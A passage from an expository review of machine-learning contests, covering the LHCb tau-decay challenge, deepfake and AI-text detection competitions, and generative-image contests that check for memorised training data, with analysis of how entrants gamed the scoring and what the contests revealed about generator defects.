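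They also showed that an entrant can do this by accident. They invented a small data set with three features: one that separates signal from background, one that only reflects errors in the simulation, and one that only separates control events from the others. They then generated 2,000 small random decision trees and kept the highest-scoring one that passed the agreement test. Its KS value was 0.058, well under the limit, and its AUC appeared to be 0.986. Because they had invented the data, they could also test the tree on real signal and real background, where its AUC was 0.910. The tree had used the simulation errors, and its use of the third feature had kept the agreement test from detecting this.

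The first- and third-placed teams used what the organisers call the exponential trick. In Gaitan's version, an entrant raises each score to the 5,000th power and adds a little random noise:

$$p' = 0.99\,p^{5000} + 0.01 \times \text{random number}$$

A score of 0.9999 becomes about 0.6, while a score of 0.99 becomes practically zero. With a classifier that uses the mass, signal events score extremely close to 1, and the power reduces nearly all other scores to almost zero, including those of real and simulated control events. Rounding aside, the power alone would not make the classifier pass the tests, because both tests depend only on the order of the scores, which the power preserves. But the noise scrambles the scores that are almost zero. The real and simulated control events then look alike, and the background looks the same at every mass. The signal events stay above the noise, so the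 contest score hardly changes.

*Flavours of Physics* (Wójcik, 2015) describes the more open approach that took fourth place. Wójcik first built a classifier that passed both tests comfortably, then gave 8.5% of the final score to a bell-shaped function of the calculated mass, centred on the tau's mass. This raised the contest score from 0.980 to 0.9998 and brought the mass test result to 0.00194, just inside the limit of 0.002.

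| Classifier | Contest score | Agreement test (limit 0.09) | Mass test (limit 0.002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaitan, with mass and badly simulated features | 0.9999920 | 0.2226 | 0.0848 |
| The same, after the exponential trick | 0.9999921 | 0.0088 | 0.0014 |
| Wójcik, before adding the mass | 0.9804 | 0.058 | 0.0011 |
| Wójcik, after adding the mass | 0.9998 | 0.058 | 0.00194 |

Likhomanenko and colleagues considered stopping the contest to fix the data and the scoring, but they could not say in strict mathematical terms what a better test should check. They let the contest continue and warned on the forum about how such classifiers would affect the physics. For example, a classifier that rejects nearly all the control events leaves LHCb with few events to measure the signal against, which makes the search less sensitive. Afterwards they suggested also comparing the scores of simulated signal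 with those of simulated control events, but they doubted that any such scheme could prevent every trick.

### How much the entrants found out about the simulator

The perfect scores are weak evidence that entrants had found errors in the simulation. Gaitan called the exponential trick "useless for physics" because it only exploited the gap in the background. The calculated masses were enough for a score of 0.9998, so simulation errors could have added at most 0.0002.

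The agreement test gives better evidence. Gaitan's first classifier had a KS value of 0.2226 on the control events. KS can never exceed the total variation distance, so that distance between the real and simulated versions of this decay is at least about 0.22, sampling error aside. Chrząszcz had described the control decay as well modelled in the simulation. That was fair for the features LHCb used in its own search, but a classifier with access to all the features revealed a clear difference. This classifier had not been trained on control events, so one trained to separate the real from the simulated ones would probably have revealed a larger difference.

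The contest did not produce a list of what was wrong with the simulator. A single KS value of 0.22 doesn't show which features were badly simulated, and an entrant who found such a feature could gain more by using it quietly than by explaining it to LHCb. Entrants explained a great deal on the forum and in write-ups, but mostly about how to calculate the mass, pass the tests, or train a classifier less affected by the errors.

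### The Physics Prize

The organisers had expected that entrants might get round the tests, and had set aside a separate award for the model most useful to LHCb. *Physics Prize Flavours of Physics Challange* (Chrząszcz, 2015) reports that LHCb members judged entries on simplicity or originality, computing needs, suitability for regular use, and how well they worked with little training data. They examined the top 20 participants' solutions and found several that had avoided the unphysical tricks. They gave two awards of $2,000 instead of one, to Vicens Gaitan and Alexander Rakhlin.

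Gaitan won for a method called data doping. It adds simulated control events to the training set and labels them as background, so that a classifier can no longer identify signal just by whether an event looks simulated. Gaitan also left out the mass and any features that made it easy to calculate. With 3,960 added events, the classifier scored 0.9893 and passed both tests without the exponential trick. Gaitan described this as breaking the rules, because it used the control events during training. Doping also relies on both decays having the same simulation errors. If a classifier can still recognise the control events in some other way, it can learn to label those as background and keep using the simulation errors to classify everything else. Louppe and Head had described this loophole.

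Rakhlin trained 20 neural networks on the main task and passed their combined output to another network, which adjusted the scores slightly until they met the limits of both tests. The contest score dropped only in the third decimal place. Chrząszcz praised the approach for dealing with scarce data and an imperfect simulation, two common problems in the study of rare decays. But the second network was tuned directly on the test results, and Louppe and Head's example shows that a good result on the agreement test doesn't prove that a classifier ignores simulation errors. Keeping the adjustment small reduces the risk that the final scores depend on those errors, but doesn't remove it.

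Gaitan's 0.9893 would have ranked below Wójcik's 0.9998 and the perfect scores above it, so the leaderboard put a method that LHCb could use below several that it couldn't. The prize money also favoured leaderboard rank. The three main prizes totalled $15,000, and the first was worth $7,000 according to Yandex's announcement of the contest, *Now We're Looking for Lepton Flavour Violation*. Likhomanenko and colleagues advise future organisers to make special prizes at least as large as those for the ranking.

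Even the Physics Prize rewarded ways of working around the simulator's errors, whereas a contest meant to improve the simulator would have to reward descriptions of them. The organisers already had suitable data, because they had published a file of control events labelled as real or simulated so that entrants could check their classifiers. Unlike in the training data, both classes in that file came from the same decay, so differences between real and simulated events could not be confused with differences between signal and background. One technique in the organisers' summary would have produced a rough list of the simulator's faults. It starts with a classifier that uses every feature, then removes features one at a time to lower the KS value as far as possible. The removed features are the most likely to be badly simulated.

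In *Classification with a control channel*, Louppe and Head propose correcting the simulated data before training a classifier on them. An analyst would use the control events to learn how real and simulated data differ, for instance as a density ratio, and then reweight the simulated signal accordingly. This method also assumes that the simulation's errors are the same for both decays, but it corrects the simulated data instead of trying to stop classifiers from using those errors.

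The organisers' accounts give no sign that anyone told the simulation's developers about the mismatches. Likhomanenko and colleagues list lessons about scoring and data analysis methods, and Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin discuss the winning methods and the weaknesses of the tests. In *Report from the Heavy Flavor Data Mining Workshop*, Chrząszcz (2016) describes the follow-up meeting in Zurich, where Gaitan and Rakhlin presented their solutions, and recommends their methods to other physicists but doesn't mention any change to the simulation. LHCb's developers may have heard about the mismatches informally, and they must have known about some of them before the contest began.

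## Contests to detect AI-made text, images and video

LHCb never asked entrants what was wrong with its simulator. Organizers of contests to detect AI-made content rarely ask what the generators get wrong either, because they aim to catch fakes. They want a classifier that works on generators absent from its training data, and they care less about how it does so. Disclosure requirements for entrants range from nothing to written explanations for 200,000 images.

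### The Deepfake Detection Challenge and the student competition of 2022

Facebook (now Meta) ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge on Kaggle from December 2019 to March 2020, with $1 million in prizes. Entrants had to recognise deepfakes, videos in which software has replaced one person's face with another's. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes a training set of about 119,000 ten-second clips of paid actors, 100,000 of them deepfakes made with several face-swapping methods.

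According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), 2,114 participants submitted 35,109 models. The best accuracy was 82.56% on the public test set and 65.18% on a hidden set of 10,000 videos. The top two models on the hidden set had ranked fourth and 37th on the public leaderboard.

Half of the hidden videos came from the internet, and the classifiers had the most trouble with these. The contest used log loss, which penalizes confident wrong answers most heavily. Always answering "50%" gives a log loss of 0.69. The five winners scored between 0.17 and 0.22 on Facebook's own videos but between 0.66 and 0.70 on the internet videos, about the same as always answering "50%". They could still rank fake internet videos above real ones to some extent, with a best AUC of 0.734.

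Facebook's own videos are the more useful half for finding defects, because the real and altered clips came from the same pool of filmed actors. The winners' classifiers were good at separating these, so they must have detected something about the face-swapping methods. But the organisers' summaries of the winning entries describe the types of network and training tricks, not what was wrong with the fakes. The summaries also conflict about the networks. Meta states that all five winners used EfficientNet, while Dolhansky and colleagues list Xception for second place. Several winners hid parts of the faces during training so that their networks would not depend on a single region. This probably helped with unfamiliar videos, but it makes it harder to tell what a network relies on.

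The contest did produce a list of defects, but the organisers wrote it themselves after looking at the videos. The most common method handled glasses and extreme poses poorly. FSGAN produced uneven skin tones in dark scenes, Neural Talking Heads tended to give everyone similar eyes, and a modified StyleGAN produced eyes that wandered in different directions. Developers of such software could work on these defects, but neither account links any of them to a winning classifier.

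The five winners' overall log losses ranged from 0.428 to 0.437. *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations* (2023) argues that removing a few fakes or blurring the videos slightly more could have changed their order. With $1 million depending on differences this small, entrants had good reason to add another network to their ensembles instead of studying the fakes.

The 2022 IEEE Video and Image Processing Cup, a student competition, required more disclosure. Cozzolino, Nagano and colleagues (2023) report in *Synthetic Image Detection* that the three finalists had to write a four-page paper and give a talk, and that judges marked both. The organisers also cropped and resized every test image to 200 × 200 pixels and compressed it as a JPEG to reduce incidental clues such as image size, since some generators only produce certain sizes.

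Some teams gave their networks the image in a different colour coding, or its Fourier spectrum, which records how much coarse and fine detail it contains. They did this because generators reproduce the natural correlation between colour channels poorly, and because the step that enlarges a small image to full size leaves regular peaks in the spectrum. The students were exploiting defects already described in the research literature, much as the Heidelberg group had done with uneven rates of evolution. The organisers ended by calling for methods that show which traces a classifier uses.

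### Kaggle's essay contest

More than 4,300 participants entered Kaggle's "LLM: Detect AI Generated Text", which ended in January 2024. They had to distinguish essays written by school students from essays written by language models.

Entrants had to find most of their own training data. One entrant, thedrcat (2023), complained in *daigt proper train dataset* that no proper training set existed and built one from student essays and the output of ChatGPT, Llama and Falcon. The winning team trained its own generators. Its published code, *1st Place Solution for LLM*, includes commands for fine-tuning nine language models to generate text, from GPT-2 to a 13-billion-parameter Llama. Such commands help other people rebuild the classifier, but they don't show which properties of an essay identify it as AI-written.

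The methods and data that entrants shared point to three kinds of signal. *Kaggle-LLM-Detect_AI_Generated_Text* (Lizhecheng02, 2024) describes training a new tokenizer, a program that cuts text into common fragments, and combining it with decision-tree classifiers. Word fragments carry information about vocabulary and phrasing, where language models may really differ from students, and also about spelling and subject matter.

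Spelling became an issue because entrants suspected that the hidden essays contained corrupted text. The data set *LLM* by carlmcbrideellis, a set of 4,900 generated essays, includes a second version with "15 percent corruption", following a forum discussion on how to simulate the hidden data. An essay's subject could be a clue because the essays answered set questions. Another data set by carlmcbrideellis lists some of these questions, such as "Exploring Venus", "The Face on Mars" and "Car-free cities".

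| Signal | A real difference in writing if | An artefact if |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and phrasing | models prefer other words than students who answer the same question | the two groups answered different questions |
| Typing errors | students make them and models don't | someone added or removed them when preparing the data |
| Subject matter | models drift away from the question they were given | the organisers used some questions more often for one class |

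A classifier that counts fragments can use all of these at once, so its score does not show how much each contributes. Giving both classes the same questions and the same spelling correction would help to measure each contribution.

Many classifiers also did worse on the final data. CLIST's *LLM* (2024) gives the standings of some entrants. The one in 8th place scored 0.96, apparently 0.006 lower than on the public leaderboard, while the one in 2,238th place scored 0.84, apparently a drop of 0.104. The weaker classifiers had probably learned some quirks of particular generators or of the public test data. Entrants also trained on a mixture of many models' output, so no single developer could have learned what to fix, even from a sound feature.

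A newer contest, the *2026 GenAI Text Challenge* run by the US standards agency NIST, also includes the makers of generators. Some teams build generators whose text should pass as human, others write prompts, and others build classifiers to recognise the generated text.

### The Counter Turing Test on images

*Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Imanpour and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest at a workshop in March 2025. The organisers took 16,000 photographs with captions from MS COCO, a public image collection, and gave each caption to five generators: three versions of Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 6. Entrants had to decide whether an image was real, and then which generator had produced it.

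Ten teams submitted results. The best score for telling real content from generated content was 0.8334, compared with 0.8014 for the organisers' baseline, a network that used only the Fourier spectrum. For naming the generator, the best score was 0.4986 and the baseline's was 0.4491.

The first of these results is weaker than it looks. Five out of six images in the collection are generated, so if the test set has the same mix, labelling every image as generated is right 83.3% of the time. The contest used the weighted F1 score, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes in proportion to their size. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.) Labelling every image as generated would score about 0.76 on this measure. The five best entries all scored within 0.002 of 0.833, which is the accuracy of labelling every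 image as generated. That may be a coincidence, but the report gives no balanced accuracies to rule out the possibility that the entries did no better than this rule.

Roy and colleagues summarise the methods of the seven teams that submitted papers, which do not include SeeTrails, the winner of both tasks. Some of the seven used inputs that a person could name. NYCU, in third place, added frequency features and the error that remains when a network reconstructs the image. TAHAKOM used other colour codings, and Nitiz, in eighth place, built a network with separate streams for texture, colour and shape. In these summaries, Roy and colleagues don't explain what is wrong with the colours or textures of generated images.

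The data could also contain artefacts, despite the matching captions. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Image Detection* (Roy, Aziz et al., 2026) states that all the images have the same native resolution. This is hard to believe, since MS COCO's photographs are at most 640 pixels on the longer side and DALL-E 3's images are at least 1,024. The paper also describes altered copies of the generated images, but not of the photographs. These copies have halved brightness, added noise or heavy JPEG compression, which would have revealed that they were generated if they had been in a contest set. The stated total of exactly 16,000 images per source suggests that the organisers left them out.

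### SAFE: blind tests on synthetic video

Entrants in the 2025 SAFE challenge submitted programs that ran, without a network connection, on videos the entrants never saw. They received scores for part of the data, broken down by source, with the sources unnamed. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball et al., 2026) reports more than 600 submissions from 12 teams.

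The videos came from 13 generators and 21 real sources, including drones, lectures and dashboard cameras. To match the content of real and generated videos, the organisers took a still frame and a description from each of 100 real videos and had ten of the generators make a video from every pair. The best team, from the University of Naples, had a balanced accuracy of 0.86. In a second task, the organisers processed the videos in ways that are common online, and the same team's balanced accuracy fell to 0.74.

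Entrants could keep their methods private, and the organisers had no access to the code or the trained models. In the contest described in *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026), however, the top entrants had to hand over both so that the organisers could check for cheating by running them on another secret test set. An organiser who has the model can also probe it for the features it uses.

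Even so, the SAFE results contain much information about features, because the organisers changed the videos in known ways. The table gives the average AUC of the top five teams.

| Processing | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Text added over the picture | 0.83 |
| Compression with H.264, a common video format | 0.77 |
| Blur | 0.74 |
| Added noise | 0.72 |
| Filming the video from a screen | 0.62 |

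Compression barely changes what a viewer sees. It should hardly affect a classifier that relied on impossible shadows or people with three arms, so these classifiers were probably using faint traces in the pixels. Added noise made the winning team's classifier miss more generated videos but did not cause more false alarms on real ones. Trapeznikov and colleagues' explanation is that real cameras always produce noise and generators do not. This gives a feature description, "generated videos lack camera noise," that anyone with fresh videos could measure.

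The results by source show that the teams had found different things. On videos from a generator called Video-01, the team ISPL-Realynx had an AUC of 0.96 and the team DASH had 0.62. On real dashboard footage, ISPL-Realynx had 0.49 and DASH had 0.95. That variety is encouraging for open contests, but the dashboard videos ran at 10 frames a second and used an older format than nearly all the others, so the gap between the teams there may be due to an artefact.

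A more general worry is that the real and generated videos had different compression histories. The organisers left the generated videos unaltered, while the real ones had been through cameras, websites and trimming, and nobody knows their full history. Some of the signal that compression destroyed may have been traces left by the websites.

One disclosed training method avoids this problem. Several top teams passed real frames through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and then rebuilds it, and trained their classifiers to tell the rebuilt frames from the originals. Both versions of a frame show the same thing, so the classifier can only learn traces of the rebuilding. DASH trained on a single generator with this method and still reached an AUC of 0.88 across all 13 generators. Many video generators also end by rebuilding images from a code, and this step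 seems to leave similar traces in all of them.

### Scoring written explanations

The Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge of July 2026 is the first of these contests to require an explanation for every answer. The fakes are images that a generator has edited, for example by adding, removing or changing an object. For each of 200,000 hidden test images, entrants had to submit a label, a detailed explanation for technical users and a short one for the general public.

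Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge*, set out the scoring in full. Half of the final score is for detection, *D*, and the other half is for the explanations:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}D + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.4\cdot\frac{E_{\text{technical}}+E_{\text{public}}}{2} + 0.6\cdot\frac{G_{\text{objects}}+G_{\text{evidence}}}{2}\right)$$

The two *E* terms compare an explanation with a reference text. The term for the technical explanation is BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. The term for the public explanation weights BERTScore at 70% and an estimate of how simple the language is at 30%.

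An explanation that identifies the wrong object as suspicious can still get a high BERTScore if its wording is close to the reference, so the organisers added the two *G* terms, which apply to the technical explanation. A language model lists the suspicious objects and the visual evidence in both the entrant's text and the reference, then checks which items in each text the other supports. Suppose an entrant gives three pieces of evidence, the reference gives two, and they agree on one. The precision is 1/3, the recall is 1/2, and the F1 score is 0.4, close to the best finalist's average of 0.42 for evidence.

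This scoring only checks whether the explanation agrees with the reference, not whether it is the classifier's true reason. The leading teams used one set of models to classify the images and another to write the explanations. The winner, Pixel Sleuth, classified with networks based on DINOv3, a large pretrained image model, and trained a separate language model to write the kind of text that scores well. The label could depend on pixel noise while the explanation describes a crooked lamp post. Team1 had the lowest detection score of the five finalists (0.917) but the second-best scores for objects and evidence. HIT VIRLAB fed its classifier's features into the model that wrote the explanations, and came last on both.

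The scoring also makes the contest less useful for finding unknown defects, because it rewards entrants only for flaws the organisers have already listed. If an entrant reports a real flaw that is missing from the reference, the extra item lowers the entrant's precision.

The organisers could test whether an explanation matches the classifier by repairing the crooked lamp post, leaving the rest of the image alone and checking whether the classifier's score changes. They would need the trained model for this, which is another reason to require it.

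### Strong image generators and how easily classifiers recognise them

The scores in these contests depend on unfamiliar generators and damaged files, so they understate how different generated images are from real ones when a classifier can train on the generator it will be tested on. A developer testing its own model can train a classifier this way. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this case with diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step.

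They chose generators that do well on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual measure of image quality. It runs real and generated images through a network trained to recognise objects, then compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of the network's outputs:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower score is better, and differences that change neither the means nor the covariances do not affect it. All the images in the table come from or imitate two standard collections, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures) and ImageNet. ResNet-50, ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T are common types of image classifier.

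| Comparison | FID | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and the generator EDM | 1.79 | 96.3% | 89.4% | 98.4% |
| ImageNet and U-ViT-H/2 | 2.29 | 99.95% | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet and EDM2-XXL | 1.81 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| EDM2-XS and EDM2-XXL | 2.91 and 1.81 | 74.9% | 59.6% | 57.4% |

As a check, they split the output of a single generator into two classes, and classifier accuracy was between 50% and 51%. The last row compares a small and a large generator of the same design. People can see that the large one is better, and 19 students in a study did about as well as the classifiers. When the two generators were U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2, which are of similar quality, the students were close to guessing, while ResNet-50 was right 99.7% of the time. So a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how good the images look.

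The result also depends on the classifier's earlier training. The supplement to *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* reports that classifiers without pretraining reached only 53% to 57% on CIFAR-10. Like the first network in CaloChallenge, they missed much of the difference between real and generated data.

To find out what the classifiers used, You and colleagues removed parts of the images from U-ViT-H/2 and ImageNet and trained new classifiers on what was left. Classifiers given only the central 16 × 16 pixels were still 99.78% accurate. A patch that small rarely contains a recognisable object, so the classifiers didn't need errors such as odd faces or missing legs. The researchers then filtered the images by frequency, which separates overall shapes and gradual shading (low frequencies) from edges and texture (high frequencies). Accuracy stayed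 high with any frequency range except the very lowest. They conclude that the generator has learned coarse structure well and fine detail less well.

The lowest range contains only 441 of the 65,536 frequency components in a 256 × 256 image, so some drop was to be expected. But the classifier was almost always right on the central patch, which has just 256 pixels, so the conclusion seems sound.

The source of the fine differences remains uncertain. ImageNet consists of JPEG files, and the study describes no step to give both classes the same compression. File format cannot fully explain the differences, because the classifiers also separated images generated by U-ViT-H/2 from those generated by DiT-XL/2. It could still have contributed to the accuracies on real images.

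These findings fit poorly with the results of the Counter Turing Test. Roy and colleagues infer from the low scores for naming the generator that generators increasingly leave the same traces. A study by You and colleagues used classifiers to distinguish among MS COCO photographs and the output of three text-to-image generators, one of which was also in the contest. With 10,000 training images from each source, ResNet-50 was right 93% of the time. The contest had more generators, three of them versions of Stable Diffusion, but the gap between 93% accuracy and the contest's F1 score of 0.50 suggests that its entries or data also had problems.

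### Why the complexity of the data matters

Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, asked which kinds of images make generated copies easiest to recognise. They trained the same type of diffusion model on each of 19 image collections, from handwritten digits to photographs of food, all at 32 × 32 pixels. They measured each collection's complexity by how much its images shrink when saved as PNG files, then trained six classifiers on each collection.

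On average, AI-made images were easiest to detect in collections of medium complexity. Accuracy was 76% for simple pictures of clothing, 98.5% for satellite images and 85% for food. The proposed explanation is that a generator learns simple images almost perfectly, while its mistakes are harder to spot in very varied images.

Accuracy varied widely around these averages, depending on the classifier. The strongest, a pretrained network that the researchers trained further on each task, was right 99.9% of the time on food images, while the weakest, a small network with about 40,000 parameters, was right 58% of the time. So complex images do contain mistakes, but a small classifier misses them. Higher resolution also helps. On a set of medical scans, every classifier was more accurate at 128 × 128 pixels than at 32 × 32.

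### Winning classifiers that nobody can describe

The winners of most of the image and video contests used large pretrained networks. They could explain how they had trained the networks, but not which features the networks used to detect generated content. This is a serious objection to using such contests to diagnose generative models. If these networks beat detectors built on features people can describe, the organisers will get high scores without learning what the defects are. Requiring explanations may not help, since entrants can train a language model to produce whatever text scores well.

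Another test by Aczel and colleagues weakens the objection that the small network's poor result on food seems to support. They gave the same network the Fourier spectrum of each image instead of its pixels, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 57.7% to 98.5%, close to the strongest classifier's 99.9%. They kept only the strength of each frequency, which leaves out where things are in the picture. Nearly all of the difference is therefore visible in how much detail of each fineness and direction the images contain. A developer can plot that, so on these images the large network was not relying on something impossible to describe. On the handwritten digits, however, using the spectrum made the small network less accurate.

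A better reply is that a description can be useful even if it isn't the classifier's true reason. Someone who wants to repair a generator needs to know whether a statement about its output is correct. Suppose an entrant's network relies on pixel noise, but the entrant looks through the images the network classified with most confidence and reports that generated clocks nearly always show ten past ten. The organisers can test this by checking the clocks in fresh images, without examining the network. The Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge could not have confirmed such a claim, because it compares explanations with references one image at a time rather than measuring a property across many images.

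A confirmed description may still cover only a small part of what the network detects. A simple check is to measure how well the described feature alone separates the two classes. If it gives a balanced accuracy of 60% and the best network gives 99%, most of the difference remains undescribed. Removing the feature and looking for a drop in accuracy can mislead. In experiments by You and colleagues, the classifiers stayed accurate after losing almost any part of the image, so a correct description could seem irrelevant.

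The harder problem may be that pixel-level traces are so easy to detect that entrants have no reason to look for visible mistakes such as strange clocks. A difference in file type would have the same effect. Organisers could shrink, blur and recompress both the real and the generated images until the fine traces are mostly gone, and ask entrants to describe how they can still tell the two apart.

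## Image generation contests and copied training data

Memorisation of training data leaves nothing odd in a picture for a classifier to use, so blurring and recompressing images would not help anyone find a generator that copies. Memorisation matters most in medicine, where a copied scan can compromise a patient's privacy. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) cites an evaluation by Dar and colleagues in which over 37% of patient records were memorised and nearly 70% of generated samples were copies of patients' data.

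### Why copies pass as real

Suppose a generator returns random pictures from its 10,000 training photographs. These pictures are genuine, so they contain no faults to detect, and they come from the same source as the rest of the reference data. A rule written by someone who doesn't know which photographs the developers used will therefore label about the same share of each group "real". Its expected accuracy is 50%, the same as for a perfect generator.

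A classifier could still succeed by noticing repeats. If the organisers publish 50,000 outputs, each photograph appears about five times, and a large enough classifier can learn to recognise it. But this doesn't work if the organisers use the training photographs as their real examples, because every picture is then labelled both real and generated.

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020) point out in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* that the usual quality scores, such as the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), reward slight variations of the training images. They mention one exception, a version of Lopez-Paz and Oquab's test that pools training and generated items and classifies each by the label of its nearest neighbour. If a generator reproduces the whole training set, every item's nearest neighbour is its own copy in the other class, and the accuracy is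 zero. An accuracy far below 50% can therefore be a warning sign too.

### Kaggle's dog pictures

In 2019 Kaggle ran Generative Dog Images, a contest to build generators. Entrants received 20,579 photographs of dogs and submitted code that had to produce 10,000 small pictures. The code had nine hours on one graphics processor and no internet access. Bai, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Sample Memorization*, count 924 teams and 11,192 submissions. (The organisers' earlier abstract, *Dog Image Generation Competition on Kaggle* (2019), gives over 37,000, possibly by a different way of counting.)

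The organisers wanted to rank entries by FID, where lower is better, but they expected entrants to exploit its weakness for copies. So they designed a memorisation-informed version, MiFID. A neural network first turns every picture into a list of numbers. For each generated picture *g*, the organisers find the most similar training picture *t* and subtract the cosine similarity of the two lists from 1. The average of these differences over all generated pictures is the memorisation distance *s*:

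$$s=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\min_{t\in T}\left(1-\frac{|\langle g,t\rangle|}{|g|\,|t|}\right)$$

$$\text{MiFID}=\begin{cases}\text{FID}/(s+\epsilon) & \text{if } s<\tau\\ \text{FID} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *τ* is a threshold and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The default threshold is 0.1 in the TorchMetrics software library's version, *Memorization-Informed Frechet Inception Distance (MiFID)*. With that setting, an entry with an FID of 20 keeps that score if its distance is 0.11, but gets about 222 if its distance is 0.09.

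Because the penalty began abruptly at a threshold, entrants had an incentive to stop just short of it. Some used autoencoders to rebuild the training photographs with slight compression to avoid the penalty, much as entrants in the LHCb contest had disguised their scores to pass its tests. For the private leaderboard, the organisers switched to another network that separated copiers from other entrants more clearly, and they set the threshold after the deadline.

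They also read the code of the top 1,000 submissions. The crudest copiers cropped the training photographs, blended them or added noise. Others trained a network to turn each input into a particular photograph. The most elaborate method was the "memorisation GAN". An ordinary generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator and a classifier against each other. These entrants first trained the classifier on the training photographs alone, until it recognised only those, and froze it. They then trained the generator to produce images the classifier accepted, with a separate input for each photograph. The result looked like a normal GAN and scored among the best entries. The organisers banned it after a long debate.

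Bai and colleagues later analysed 500 legitimate submissions, so perhaps half of the top 1,000 had copied. The organisers had predicted the copying, so the contest did not discover it. But some copies differed enough from the originals to escape the penalty, and reading the code exposed them, which is another reason to require entrants to submit their code.

Among the legitimate submissions, FID and memorisation distance had a correlation above 0.95, meaning that entries with better scores produced pictures closer to the training photographs. Bai and colleagues conclude that unintentional memorisation is serious and common. That may be true, but the correlation is weak evidence for it, because a generator that gets better at drawing dogs should move closer to all real dogs, including the ones it trained on. Bai and colleagues accept that some correlation is natural, but find it suspicious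 that it persists among the top 100 entries, whose quality people can hardly tell apart. However, both measures use the same network's features, which can reflect differences that people don't see. A better check would compare the pictures' distance to the training photographs with their distance to photographs of dogs that were not used in training.

### The AAPM challenge

*Report on the AAPM Grand Challenge on deep generative modeling* (Deshpande, Kelkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest for image generators that the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) held in 2023. The training data were about 108,000 slices of virtual breasts. A program had made them, so the organisers knew what statistics to expect. They received 58 submissions from 12 entrants and tested 10,000 images from each.

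To find copies, the organizers traced the boundary between fatty and glandular tissue in every generated image and correlated it with the boundary in every training image. They treated a correlation above 0.9 as a suspected copy and checked it by eye. They had set this limit by comparing 3,000 training images with all the others and going one standard deviation above the highest correlation. An image could therefore pass if it was no closer to a training image than some training images were to each other. Because the training set had up to 15 slices of each virtual breast, a generator might have passed the check while reproducing a breast at a slightly different depth, which would still leak data if the breast were a real patient's.

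The organisers excluded three of the 12 entrants, two for a poor FID and one for both a poor FID and copying. They ranked the other nine on more than 3,400 features, most of which the entrants did not know about. The ranking agreed poorly with FID, and even the winner, a diffusion model, came eighth of nine on texture. The organisers also looked through the images and found that different generators made the same kinds of mistakes.

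| Fault | Entrants affected, of nine |
|---|---|
| Sharp breaks in the ligaments | 2, including the winner |
| Ligaments that fade into the background | the other 7 |
| Nearly the same ligaments in image after image | 2 |
| Rounded patterns where one breast type has jagged "bursts" | 5 |
| Visible texture errors, such as grids | 6 |
| Tissue types that favour certain positions | 7 |
| Inexact distribution of grey levels | 9 |

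A contest to tell real images from generated ones could have found all of these faults. Some can be described as simple features, such as "generated images contain more disconnected pieces of ligament". But a generator that copied its training images would have had none of these faults, and could have won the image generation contest if the organisers had not checked for copies first.

### Comparing used images with unused ones

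To detect copying, a tester needs real items that the generator did not train on. Meehan and colleagues measure the distance *d* from each generated item to the nearest training item, and do the same for each unused real item. They then estimate

$$\Delta=\Pr\left(d_{\text{generated}}>d_{\text{unused}}\right)$$

If the generator matches the reference data without copying, Δ should be about 1/2. A value well below that means the generated items are suspiciously close to the training set. However, the test can give false alarms and can also miss real copying. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) gives an example of missed copying, in which a generator copies some items and produces others so badly that the two effects on Δ cancel out.

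False alarms are the other problem. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) shows that a generator that produces only very typical items will be close to all real items, whether it trained on them or not. The older test flagged 10 of 24 generators that copied practically nothing. Majhi and Bagchi instead shuffle the labels "training" and "unused" many times and check whether the generator's output is more biased toward "training" items under the true labels than under the shuffled ones. When they counted only near-duplicates, this test caught all four generators that copied heavily and flagged none of the 24.

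They also show that diffusion models copy less when trained on more images. They trained small models on different numbers of CIFAR-10 images and generated 500 pictures with each. With 100 training images, 483 of the 500 pictures were copies. With 500 training images, 103 were copies, and with 2,000 or more, none were.

### The ImageCLEFmedical GANs contests

In the yearly ImageCLEFmedical GANs classification contest, entrants compare generated CT slices of lungs with real ones to work out which real slices the generator was trained on. They label each real slice "used" or "not used", rather than labeling images "real" or "generated".

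In 2026 the organisers supplied 10,000 generated slices, 6,400 labelled real ones and 2,140 real ones for the test. Andrei, Constantin and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task* that 37 teams registered, ten submitted entries to at least one of three tasks and six wrote papers. The organisers scored entries to this task with Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance. Half of the test slices had been used to train the generator, so kappa equals 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the accuracy, and random guessing scores zero on average.

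Entrants measured brightness, edges, texture, the frequency spectrum, and the distance from each real slice to the nearest generated ones. Some trained an autoencoder on generated slices, expecting it to rebuild the real slices used in training more accurately than the unused ones. None of these methods worked, as the table shows. The 2025 figures come from *Overview of ImageCLEFMedical 2025 GANs Task* (Andrei, Constantin and colleagues, 2025).

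| | 2025 | 2026 |
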